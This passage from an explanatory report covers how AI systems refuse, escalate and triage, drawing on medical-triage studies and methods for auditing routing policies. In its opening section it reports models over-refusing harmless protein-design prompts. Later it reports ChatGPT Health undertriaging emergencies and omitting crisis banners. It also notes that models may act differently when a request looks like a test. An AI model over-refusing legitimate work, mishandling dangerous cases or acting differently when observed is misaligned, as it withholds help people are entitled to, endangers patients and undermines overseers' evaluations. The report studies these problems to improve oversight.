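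Refusal rates are just as hard to interpret when the concern is harm. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions, which differed mainly in whether the target protein came from the human body, a dangerous germ, or a toxin or organism in the highest risk group. Given these same prompts, 19 models had outright refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well a model distinguishes high-risk prompts from harmless ones. Here, J is the share of high-risk prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its earlier versions without getting better at detecting high-risk prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. J counts every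 refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin might neutralise it.

Models refuse everyday requests far less often. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models with downloadable weights refused 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and asked for clarification on 1.1% to 1.6%. Some of those refusals were probably right, since some of the prompts may have been harmful.

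### Calling for help partway through a task

A system's need for help may become clear only after it has started. Shaikh's small language model can pass its work to a larger one. After each step of writing an answer, it re-estimates its chance of eventually being right, using signals such as its uncertainty about the next word. The developer has to learn from marked examples how often each signal accompanies a correct answer.

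The basic threshold from earlier, $q-c/L$, gains a term for the work still to do:

$$\text{threshold at step }t=q-\frac{c}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\,k}{L}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps and $k$ is the penalty for each one. A model that finishes alone incurs the penalty for every remaining step, so handing over is more attractive when many remain. In Shaikh's example, $q$ is 0.9, $c$ is 0.15, $L$ is 1, and there are 40 steps with a penalty of 0.002 each.

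Suppose the model's chance of success is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the next signal is 2.25 times as common in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail. The odds then rise to 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375 to 1, or a 77% chance. Whether that is high enough depends on how much work is left.

| | After step 20 | After step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.75 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Cost of handing over | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
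| Cost of finishing alone | 0.04 + 0.23 = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Cheaper choice | Hand over | Answer alone |

This rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of working one more step and then deciding. Another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and provides new evidence. When Shaikh's calculation includes that option, the best threshold starts at 2%, rises gradually to 8%, and jumps to 75% at the last step. The model with a 77% chance at step 20 should therefore keep working.

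In a simulation, the simple rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and got 93.4% of answers right. The best policy handed over 40% of tasks in total, got 96.0% right and cost less. The pattern reverses if steps are expensive, and at ten times the price per step, the best threshold is close to 100% for the first half of the task.

Shaikh's test on real models used a fixed threshold, so the moving threshold remains untested outside simulation. On 257 programming tasks, a small model solved 62.3% alone and a larger one solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%. In that setup, 37% of tasks were handed over, on average 29% of the way through. The two models produced slightly less text in total than the small model did alone, but that comparison doesn't account for the higher price of the larger model's text. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so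 a handover often couldn't have helped. Early signals were barely better than chance at predicting success, which is another reason to wait.

### Choosing which cases reach a person

Social media companies use language models to decide whether posts break their rules, and people review some of the decisions. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a rule to choose which decisions people should review. The rule combines the probabilities the model gave to its possible verdicts, its stated confidence, and whether its output mentioned missing evidence or an unclear policy. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on about 900 decisions about text, 150 of which were wrong.

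| Policy | Reviews | Mistakes missed | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single confidence signal | 331 | 33 | $132 | $207 |
| Learned rule | 148 | 45 | $38 | $118 |

The $38 can't be the full cost, because the 148 reviews alone cost about $80. If 150 mistakes cost $127, each costs about 85 cents, and Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of that, or 54 cents. Their formula credits each caught mistake twice, by leaving it out of the cost of mistakes and then subtracting it from the cost of reviews. The last column counts each cost once, using the numbers of missed mistakes implied by the paper's accuracy scores.

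The learned rule is still much better than the single signal, because it needs fewer than half as many reviews and misses only 12 more mistakes. But compared with having no reviewers, it saves about 7% rather than 70%. On a set of short videos, the learned rule did no better than a single signal for three open models.

Zhou and Li tried a simpler rule on 300 messages patients had sent to an online medical service. Two models each chose a disposition, and a person decided when the models disagreed. Across five pairs of mostly small models, this rule sent 32% to 43% of messages to a person. When the models agreed, how reliable their agreement was depended on what they agreed about.

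| Both models chose | Share correct, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine appointment | 54% to 63% |
| Clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency care | 45% to 56% |

Most of the wrong verdicts in the third row were overtriage, so the errors the models shared were mainly on the side of caution. Agreement on self-care looks more useful, but a clinic that accepted only those verdicts would still have to send 75% to 84% of messages to a person. If it used the pair of models that agreed on self-care most often, it would have told 75 patients to stay at home, and about 7 of them needed more care than that. These figures are uncertain because no clinician had checked the reference answers.

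### What a handover must pass on

Without a record of what has already happened, the person taking over has to start again. Shaikh's design passes on the partial reasoning, any intermediate results, the tool calls and what they returned, and the documents the model found. It passes them on as text, because one model generally can't use another's activations. A person needs text too, but also needs to know what the user has already heard. Here is what a pharmacist would need in the paracetamol case:

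| What to pass on | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|
| The request | Whether another 500 mg is all right |
| Known facts | The user took 500 mg, which didn't work well enough |
| Missing facts | When the user took it, and any other medicines |
| What the system did | Read the waiting time and limits on the label |
| What it told the user | To take no more until the pharmacist replies |
| Reason and urgency | The user can't remember the time and is in pain now |

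The reason for a handover can also determine who should receive it. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending posts with ambiguous evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the rules to prompt policy changes. In tests at NatWest, the agent detected over 90% of the cases that needed a handover, and over 90% of its handovers were appropriate. But the tests relied on set trigger phrases, and real customers may show distress less clearly.

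Giving a reviewer a suggested answer saves time but may bias them, much as a low triage level can lead a doctor to expect nothing serious. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for chest X-rays that must run a second check before it accepts an unusual or low-confidence image. If it is still unsure, it can send the image to a person with a suggested label and a rationale. Its reported accuracy of 95.3% counts those suggestions as final answers, so it doesn't measure whether they help or mislead reviewers. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the suggestion would reduce this risk.

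### Reviewers who are overloaded or too trusting

Zhou and Li's estimates for the combined system and the costs in the moderation study both assume that reviewers are always right. Even small departures from that assumption matter. The learned rule sent reviewers 105 of the model's 150 mistakes, and they would have to correct about 95 of those, or 90%, to cover the $80 cost of reviewing. If they approved half of the mistakes, the total cost would rise to $163, compared with $127 without reviewers.

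Reviewers are tempted to defer to a model that is usually right. If one in ten of its verdicts is wrong, a reviewer who approves them all unread will be right 90% of the time, which is no better than the model alone.

Long queues rush reviewers, as they do telephone triage staff. Rushed reviewers are more likely to defer to the system, because approving its suggestion is the quickest way to clear a case. Sending reviewers fewer needless cases helps, but a system also needs a rule for cases still waiting for review. A moderation system can hide a doubtful post until someone reads it. A patient's message is harder to hold because the illness may get worse, so the system should tell the patient how long a reply may take and what to do until then. If the message mentions crushing chest pain, the system should tell the patient to call an ambulance without waiting for a reviewer.

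## What happens when language models do the triage themselves?

Many people already ask a language model whether they need a doctor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In the first independent test, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from repeated questions about only two patients. Six other models undertriaged the same two patients 17% to 50% of the time, depending on how researchers worded the question and collected the answer.

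In a different test, GPT-5.2 chose the right disposition for 47% of written cases on its own. The figure rose to 95% when the model only answered the questions in a nurse guideline and a fixed rule chose the disposition.

### How ChatGPT Health performed

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs or blood results. They entered each of the 60 versions into ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. In each of the 960 prompts, they asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters, from A (stay at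 home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Three doctors set the right answers. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half had two neighbouring letters that were both acceptable. The table covers the vignettes with one correct letter.

| Correct answer | Responses | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
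| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Most of the overtriage at level A came from vignettes without test results or vital signs. ChatGPT Health rated 95% of those as too urgent, compared with 34% of those that included such findings. A user at home is more likely to lack these findings than to have them.

The 64 emergency responses concern two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in five of 32. All five came from the version with blood results. Its explanations identified the condition but treated normal potassium and kidney function readings as reassuring. The blood results seem to have made the triage worse, much as irrelevant search results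 can worsen an answer, although five responses are too few to be sure.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six emergencies, it undertriaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original two. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among real users. The better-supported finding is that it recognised obvious emergencies and had trouble with one that was still developing.

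The 16 variations don't solve this problem. The same reviewer pointed out in the published peer review file that 960 responses don't amount to 960 separate tests if most of the variations make no difference to the answer.

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would have been little use for deciding which answers to check. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer.

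### When a relative says it's nothing

The study found an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of friends or family playing down the symptoms. This figure applies only to the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those vignettes, the answer differed from the usual one in 32 of 240 responses with the reassuring remark (13.3%) and eight of 240 without it (3.3%), so the remark made a different answer about four times as common. The odds ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case, and the answers to most cases rarely changed.

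The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. If the remark had mainly led ChatGPT Health to conclude that nothing was wrong, far more than 21 should have become less urgent. Where the right answer was a single letter, C or D, undertriage was slightly less common with the remark (13%) than without it (18%), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

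The reassuring remark affected another model much more. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the diabetic patient's case without blood results. It chose the emergency department in all eight versions without the remark, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Developers therefore can't assume that if one model ignores irrelevant reassurance in a clear emergency, another will too.

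ChatGPT Health also had a safeguard for suicide risk, a banner that directed users to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven patients who had suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal ones, even though normal blood results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

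The senior author told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are weak evidence for that. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and two of 32 to a patient with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. Two patients account for nearly all the difference between the first two groups. But the banner was almost certainly unreliable, since it was missing from 183 of 224 responses.

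### The same patients, asked differently

The prompt instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. This discouraged it from looking something up or asking the user. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wanted to know how much such instructions affected the results.

The researchers took one version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the reassuring remark or the obstacle to care, and gave it to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or made the problem sound more or less urgent. Each model then answered both wordings, either with a letter or in free text. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus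 4.6, read the main recommendation in each free-text answer and assigned it a letter.

| Wording | Answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Undertriaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but undertriage of emergencies tripled from the first row to the third. Overall accuracy barely reflects this change because only four of the 60 vignettes are emergencies.

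Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage had been scored as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but most of this advice was more urgent. For the diabetic patient without blood results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no letter for "today", so the two scoring models had to choose between C, which was too slow, and D, which left out the conditions. One scored three of the 12 answers about this patient as D, and the other scored six as D.

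About 60% of all the free-text answers included conditions like these, which made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that scoring such an answer treats the first turn of a conversation as if it were the final answer. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe, because a patient may not check their glucose or may misread the result. A doctor who reviewed 23 free-text answers judged 20 of them safe, but only two were about these emergencies, and the doctor was one of the paper's authors.

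The doctor also often disagreed with the reference standard. In 15 difficult cases that the doctor reviewed a second time, the doctor's choice fell within the accepted range in only six. One disputed case was the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If that patient could reasonably be seen later the same day, much of the original 52% reflects disagreement between doctors.

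### Why the first study pointed the other way

The paper also reports an earlier study by the same group, in which models had done better with free text. That study used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely. The biggest difference was in an asthma case that each model answered 25 times in each format, with the facts unchanged.

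| Model | Chose emergency care, letter | Chose emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Requiring a letter produced failures in this study that disappeared in free text, but it removed failures in the later one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. The first study used different cases, some with fewer facts, and changed the background instructions at the same time as the format. The second held the facts fixed and changed fewer things at once. The researchers no longer defend their earlier general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

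Together, the two studies show that format can change a result a great deal, but they don't show which format is closest to real use. They also can't show whether the advice changed or only how it was scored. The paper's discussion calls the letter and the free text "identical advice", but the models wrote a new answer each time, and the limitations section says that the advice itself may have changed.

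The six models' 17% undertriage rate also doesn't refute ChatGPT Health's 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, and they ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the four emergencies, or 25%, and there are too few cases to distinguish that from 17%. They also left out every version with the reassuring remark, which had a large effect on Claude Opus.

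Reviewers raised the problem of forcing models to answer with a letter before the original study appeared. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a letter can be scored consistently without interpretation, and they added the restriction to their limitations. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete information than a vignette. Missing facts may raise the rate, but everyday wording alone made little difference when the models had to give a letter, raising undertriage from 17% to 21%.

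The instructions a model is given also affect its accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried instructing models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon it needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the 60 vignettes right with this prompt, compared with 86.7% when it answered with only a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each figure with the new prompt comes from a single run, but a 15-point drop is a good reason to retest a routing instruction whenever the model changes.

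### Did the model misjudge the danger or set the bar too high?

A model can undertriage a patient because it fails to detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but requires more certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these two causes using the same vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for its recommendation.

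The probabilities ranked patients well. On the original emergencies, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the models tested, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. When the borderline cases between C and D also counted as emergencies, it was between 0.88 and 0.94 for the models at high reasoning settings. The second range is better evidence because the first depends on the same two patients as the 52%.

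The recommendations differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Under Pauker and Kassirer's single-threshold formula, a model should recommend emergency care when the probability of an emergency is above about 17% if a miss is five times as bad, and above about 9% if it is ten times as bad. With these ratios in the prompt, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported undertriage came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary hospital visits.

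Their own result suggests this is only part of the explanation. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If false alarms didn't rise, the model must also have become better at acting on its own estimates. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and that it may not have been applying any single threshold. They couldn't check, because the January version was no longer available and OpenAI had not published its instructions.

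Stating the ratio worked better for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded with reasoning off or at a minimum. Two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. A developer who writes "a missed emergency is ten times as bad" into a prompt still has to measure how the model responds. Yamin and colleagues suggest instead choosing a threshold on a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed, then applying it to the model's probabilities outside the model.

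### Models that return a choice and a probability

Some recent systems, called decision models, return a choice and a probability instead of written advice. This removes the need to interpret free text, but the wording of the question still affects their output.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test on vignettes graded with the Emergency Severity Index. Models with at least four billion parameters were right 97% to 100% of the time when they chose from a set of triage options. But when asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", five of the model set-ups scored exactly 66.7%. Answering "yes" for every urgent but stable patient would produce that score if such patients made up a third of the vignettes. When the question was reworded, the five larger models tested with both wordings stopped doing this, and their accuracy rose by 15 to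 25 percentage points.

It's hard to call the first set of answers wrong, because many people would say that a patient with an urgent problem needs immediate care. The reference standard used "immediate" only for patients who needed resuscitation. A routing question such as "Is this request high-risk?" is ambiguous in the same way unless the developer defines "high-risk".

One small model, Laya-421M, had a very low calibration error (0.025) but missed two-thirds of the most urgent patients. It achieved the low error by answering "no" for 85% of the vignettes. Its probabilities were about right on average but did little to identify the patients who needed help.

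A scale can also leave room for uncertainty. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, has a middle category for cases where the need for emergency care depends on facts the user hasn't given. Many of the free-text answers about the diabetic patient would have belonged there. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes how a decision model called Jev handled 453 of these conversations. Jev put 154 of the 180 conditional cases in the right category, more than any of the four language models in the comparison. It sent none of the 134 non-emergencies straight to emergency care, but it put 61 of them (46%) in the middle category. If every such verdict led to a follow-up question, nearly half of the users with no emergency would have to answer one.

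### Letting a guideline decide

Janiszewski and colleagues gave the model a narrower job. Their system, ALLMTS, uses the same family of guidelines as many American telephone nurses do. It works from a nurse's note about a call, which GPT-5.2 reads in four steps.

1. It extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling.
2. A search by similarity narrows 314 guidelines to 50, and the model picks one.
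3. The model answers "true" or "false" to every question in that guideline.
4. A fixed rule takes the most urgent question with a "true" answer and returns the disposition attached to it.

Some questions redirect the system to a more suitable guideline, and it then repeats the third and fourth steps. The model never chooses the disposition. If the result is wrong, a reviewer can see which guideline or answer caused it, which is much harder with free-text advice.

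The researchers compared ALLMTS with three other ways of using GPT-5.2 on 566 written cases.

| Method | Right disposition | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model with the selected guideline in its prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Putting the right guideline in the prompt accounted for 43 points of the 48-point difference between the first and last rows. Answering each question separately and applying the fixed rule added the other five. A developer with limited time would start by improving how the system finds the right guideline.

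Web search barely helped, and on a subset of 50 cases it lowered accuracy from 42% to 38%. But the reference answers come from a commercial guideline that the model could not be expected to find online. A search might return sound advice from another service that uses different triage thresholds, and the model would still be marked wrong. The result strongly supports using a particular source when a service must follow it, but it is weaker evidence that web search doesn't improve medical advice.

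The 47% also partly reflects unfamiliar labels, since the guidelines distinguish, for example, between calling a doctor now and seeing one within four hours. When the model alone chose among just five broad levels of urgency, it was right 67% of the time. ALLMTS scored 96% on those levels, so the gap was smaller but still large.

Running the model again would not have revealed most of its mistakes. In ten runs on the 50 cases, the model alone gave the wrong level of urgency every time for 12 cases, while ALLMTS did so for none.

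### Why 95% is not a safety figure

The company that publishes the guidelines also wrote the 566 cases. A language model drafted them, nurse editors revised them, and a panel of five nurses checked them. The company built each case to test a particular question in a particular guideline, so every note contains the facts that the guideline needs. ALLMTS's 95% score shows that it follows the guideline faithfully when it has those facts, but not that the guideline is right or that a caller would have supplied those facts. The comparison with nurses has the same limit. The panel got 94.4% of the 50-case subset right and ALLMTS got 98%, a difference of about two cases.

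Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, and they also ran ALLMTS on two sets of vignettes that other researchers had written. It triaged 41% of the first set correctly and undertriaged 34%. On the second set, it triaged 58% correctly and undertriaged 29%. In more than half of its errors on the first set, it found no "true" answer and returned no disposition, which the researchers count as undertriage. Clinical experts judged that these vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require, so a nurse would have had to ask a question.

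ALLMTS can't ask questions and treats anything the note leaves out as "false", whereas a nurse has to know the answer before moving on. In the Dutch test with simulated patients, a parent mentioned a child's fall only if asked about a head injury. If the nurse hadn't asked, the note wouldn't mention the fall, ALLMTS would continue as if it hadn't happened, and the fixed rule would give the wrong disposition without any sign of doubt. The version in development is meant to add a third answer, "unknown", and a rule for handling it.

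The rule is also sensitive to questions wrongly answered "true". Suppose a guideline has 30 questions that lead to a more urgent disposition than the correct one, and the model wrongly answers "true" to each of them 1% of the time. If those mistakes were independent, the rule would overtriage 26% of patients, because a single false "true" is enough. ALLMTS overtriaged only 2%, so GPT-5.2 must have made very few such mistakes on these tidy notes. Rambling or contradictory notes could produce more.

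### What changes when a real person asks

In all these tests, researchers decided what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let members of the public decide. They gave 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally turn to.

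When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without them. Much of the models' medical knowledge didn't reach people's decisions. People often left out important facts and didn't always follow good advice. These models are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness, so a current model and a worried patient might do better or worse.

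The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, and those conversations did not predict how well real people would do. A developer who tests a routing policy only on complete requests, or on simulated users who answer every question clearly, is likely to overestimate how well it will work.

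## How can a routing policy be audited in use?

Tests before release can't show how a routing policy will handle the requests people really send, so a developer also has to check it in use. This is difficult mainly because the log shows only one kind of error. A reviewer can find a needless search in the log and see that it added nothing. But when the system answers directly and should have searched, the log contains an ordinary-looking answer and no record of what a search would have found.

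Emergency departments have the same problem. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Brooks quotes Jeremiah Hinson, who led the study in Porto Alegre, as saying "we very rarely get information about what happened to our patients". A nurse may never learn that a patient she placed at level 4 went to intensive care, or came back two days later with a serious diagnosis.

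### How unseen errors distort the figures

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are much more likely to have the definitive examination than patients who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a cancer scan for 500 people. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

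Among the people who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had biopsies, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. A quarter of the people with abnormal scans had no biopsy, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

A developer who reviews only escalated requests is like a researcher who biopsies only patients who test positive. The review can find needless searches, but not requests that should have been escalated and weren't. Escalating less, the obvious response to the needless searches, would add to these missed errors.

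### Checking both groups

The developer can take a random sample of the requests that the system answered directly and run the search for each, then take a random sample of those it escalated and get a direct answer to each. Wu and colleagues used this paired comparison. Here the developer applies it to real requests after the system has responded, so no user sees the second answer. Answers vary from run to run, so each route needs several attempts, or some chance differences will look like misses.

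Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests and answers 70,000 of them directly.

| | Answered directly | Escalated to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong route in the sample | 20 needed the tool | 200 did not need it |
| Implied errors among all requests | 1,400 misses | 12,000 needless calls |
| 95% range | 900 to 2,150 | 10,700 to 13,300 |

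If 12,000 of the 30,000 escalations were needless, the other 18,000 were right. Adding the 1,400 misses gives 19,400 requests that needed the tool. The misses are 1.4% of all requests but 7.2% of those that needed the tool. The same difference in denominators made undertriage look so rare in California. Allowing for chance in both samples, the 7.2% could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%.

A reviewer can't test every route by rerunning the request. After the conversation has ended, the reviewer can't ask the user a question or find out what a pharmacist would have told them. For those routes, the reviewer has to judge from the log whether the request lacked a necessary fact or should have gone to a person.

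### When some requests are more likely to be checked

A developer may want to check more of the requests where a mistake would do most harm. This works as long as the calculation allows for it. If request $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ requests, and the estimates are

$$\text{misses}=\sum_{\text{misses found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_{\text{needed and escalated}}1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{needed}}1/\pi_i}$$

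Suppose 5,000 of the 70,000 direct answers were about medicines, and the developer checks 500 of those and 500 of the other 65,000. Each checked medicine answer represents 10 requests, and each of the other checked answers represents 130. If reviewers find 15 misses about medicines and five elsewhere, the estimated total is 15 × 10 + 5 × 130 = 800 misses. Treating all 1,000 checked answers as one random sample would have given 1,400.

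The weights are right only if the developer knows each request's chance of selection. Complaints and cases that a reviewer happened to notice have no known chance of selection, so they belong in a separate list. A cervical screening study in India, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, nearly met this condition by offering a full examination to a random share of women with negative tests, but some women declined a biopsy. The researchers used the 670 who had one to represent all 781 who came to the clinic for examination, which assumes that those who declined were like others with the same test results. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when some users refuse to have their conversations reviewed.

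Weighting can't make up for finding very few misses. In the cancer example, finding two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding only one would raise it to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had found no missed cases, but a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The routing example rests on 20 misses, so one more would move the 7.2% by only about a third of a percentage point.

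### Why random samples fail for rare dangers

If a system handles 300 random cases without a failure, its failure rate could still be close to 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

Rare dangers are even harder to detect, because the sample may contain none of them. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 direct answers went to people who had already taken too much of a medicine. A random sample of 1,000 would include one such person on average, and more than a third of samples would include none. Oversampling questions about medicines helps only if they are labelled in the log, and a question about a headache that mentions the tablets in passing may not be.

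The developer can instead put test cases into the stream of real requests, as researchers did with simulated patients. These cases show whether the system recognises a particular danger. Like the 46% from simulated callers, the system's failure rate on them depends on which dangers the tester chose, so it shouldn't be averaged with the rate from the random sample.

### Making seeded cases pass as real

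None of the 17 Dutch centres that Derkx and colleagues tested noticed a simulated patient. The centres had agreed in advance to take part if selected, but did not know whether or when calls would come. To avoid detection, actors telephoned from home in the evening, on different days, and pretended to be in the centre's area. A panel of family doctors had judged the scripts realistic. However, the simulation caused staff to refer 2% of the callers to the centre nearest their permanent address without any triage.

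A language model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Exam-style vignettes are easy to recognise because they are tidy and complete and contain only relevant facts. Seeded cases are better if they start from real requests, with the identifying details changed and the spelling mistakes left in. They should arrive through the same interface as users' requests, since changing only the wording and answer format tripled the undertriage of emergencies in one of the tests described earlier. The developer can check whether seeded cases are recognisable by mixing them with real requests and asking reviewers, or another model, to tell them apart. If the reviewers or the model do much better than chance, the cases need rewriting. Seeded cases also must not set off real consequences, such as a call from a crisis worker.

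Derkx and colleagues used a first batch of calls to work out how many times to repeat each case. They presented each case five times to five centres and measured how much scores varied between centres, cases and repeated calls. Three calls per case were enough to give each centre a reliable average (a coefficient of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). An AI developer can do the same. If a model nearly always takes the same route on the same request, money is better spent on new cases than on further repeats.

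Seeded cases go out of date. The existing Dutch triage protocols were four years old, so the researchers revised them before writing the answer key. In an AI system, a change to a medicine's label can make the old answer wrong. Developers also fix the failures they find, after which a system may pass the familiar cases but still fail new ones of the same kind. Developers can deal with both problems by keeping a small fixed set for comparisons over time and regularly replacing the rest, provided they keep all the cases out of training data.

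### Replaying the written rule

If the routing policy is written down, an auditor can apply it to every logged case and compare the result with what the system did. For example, the auditor might find every request about a drug dose where the policy required the system to open a label and it did not. This check covers the whole log instead of a sample, and it requires no information about outcomes.

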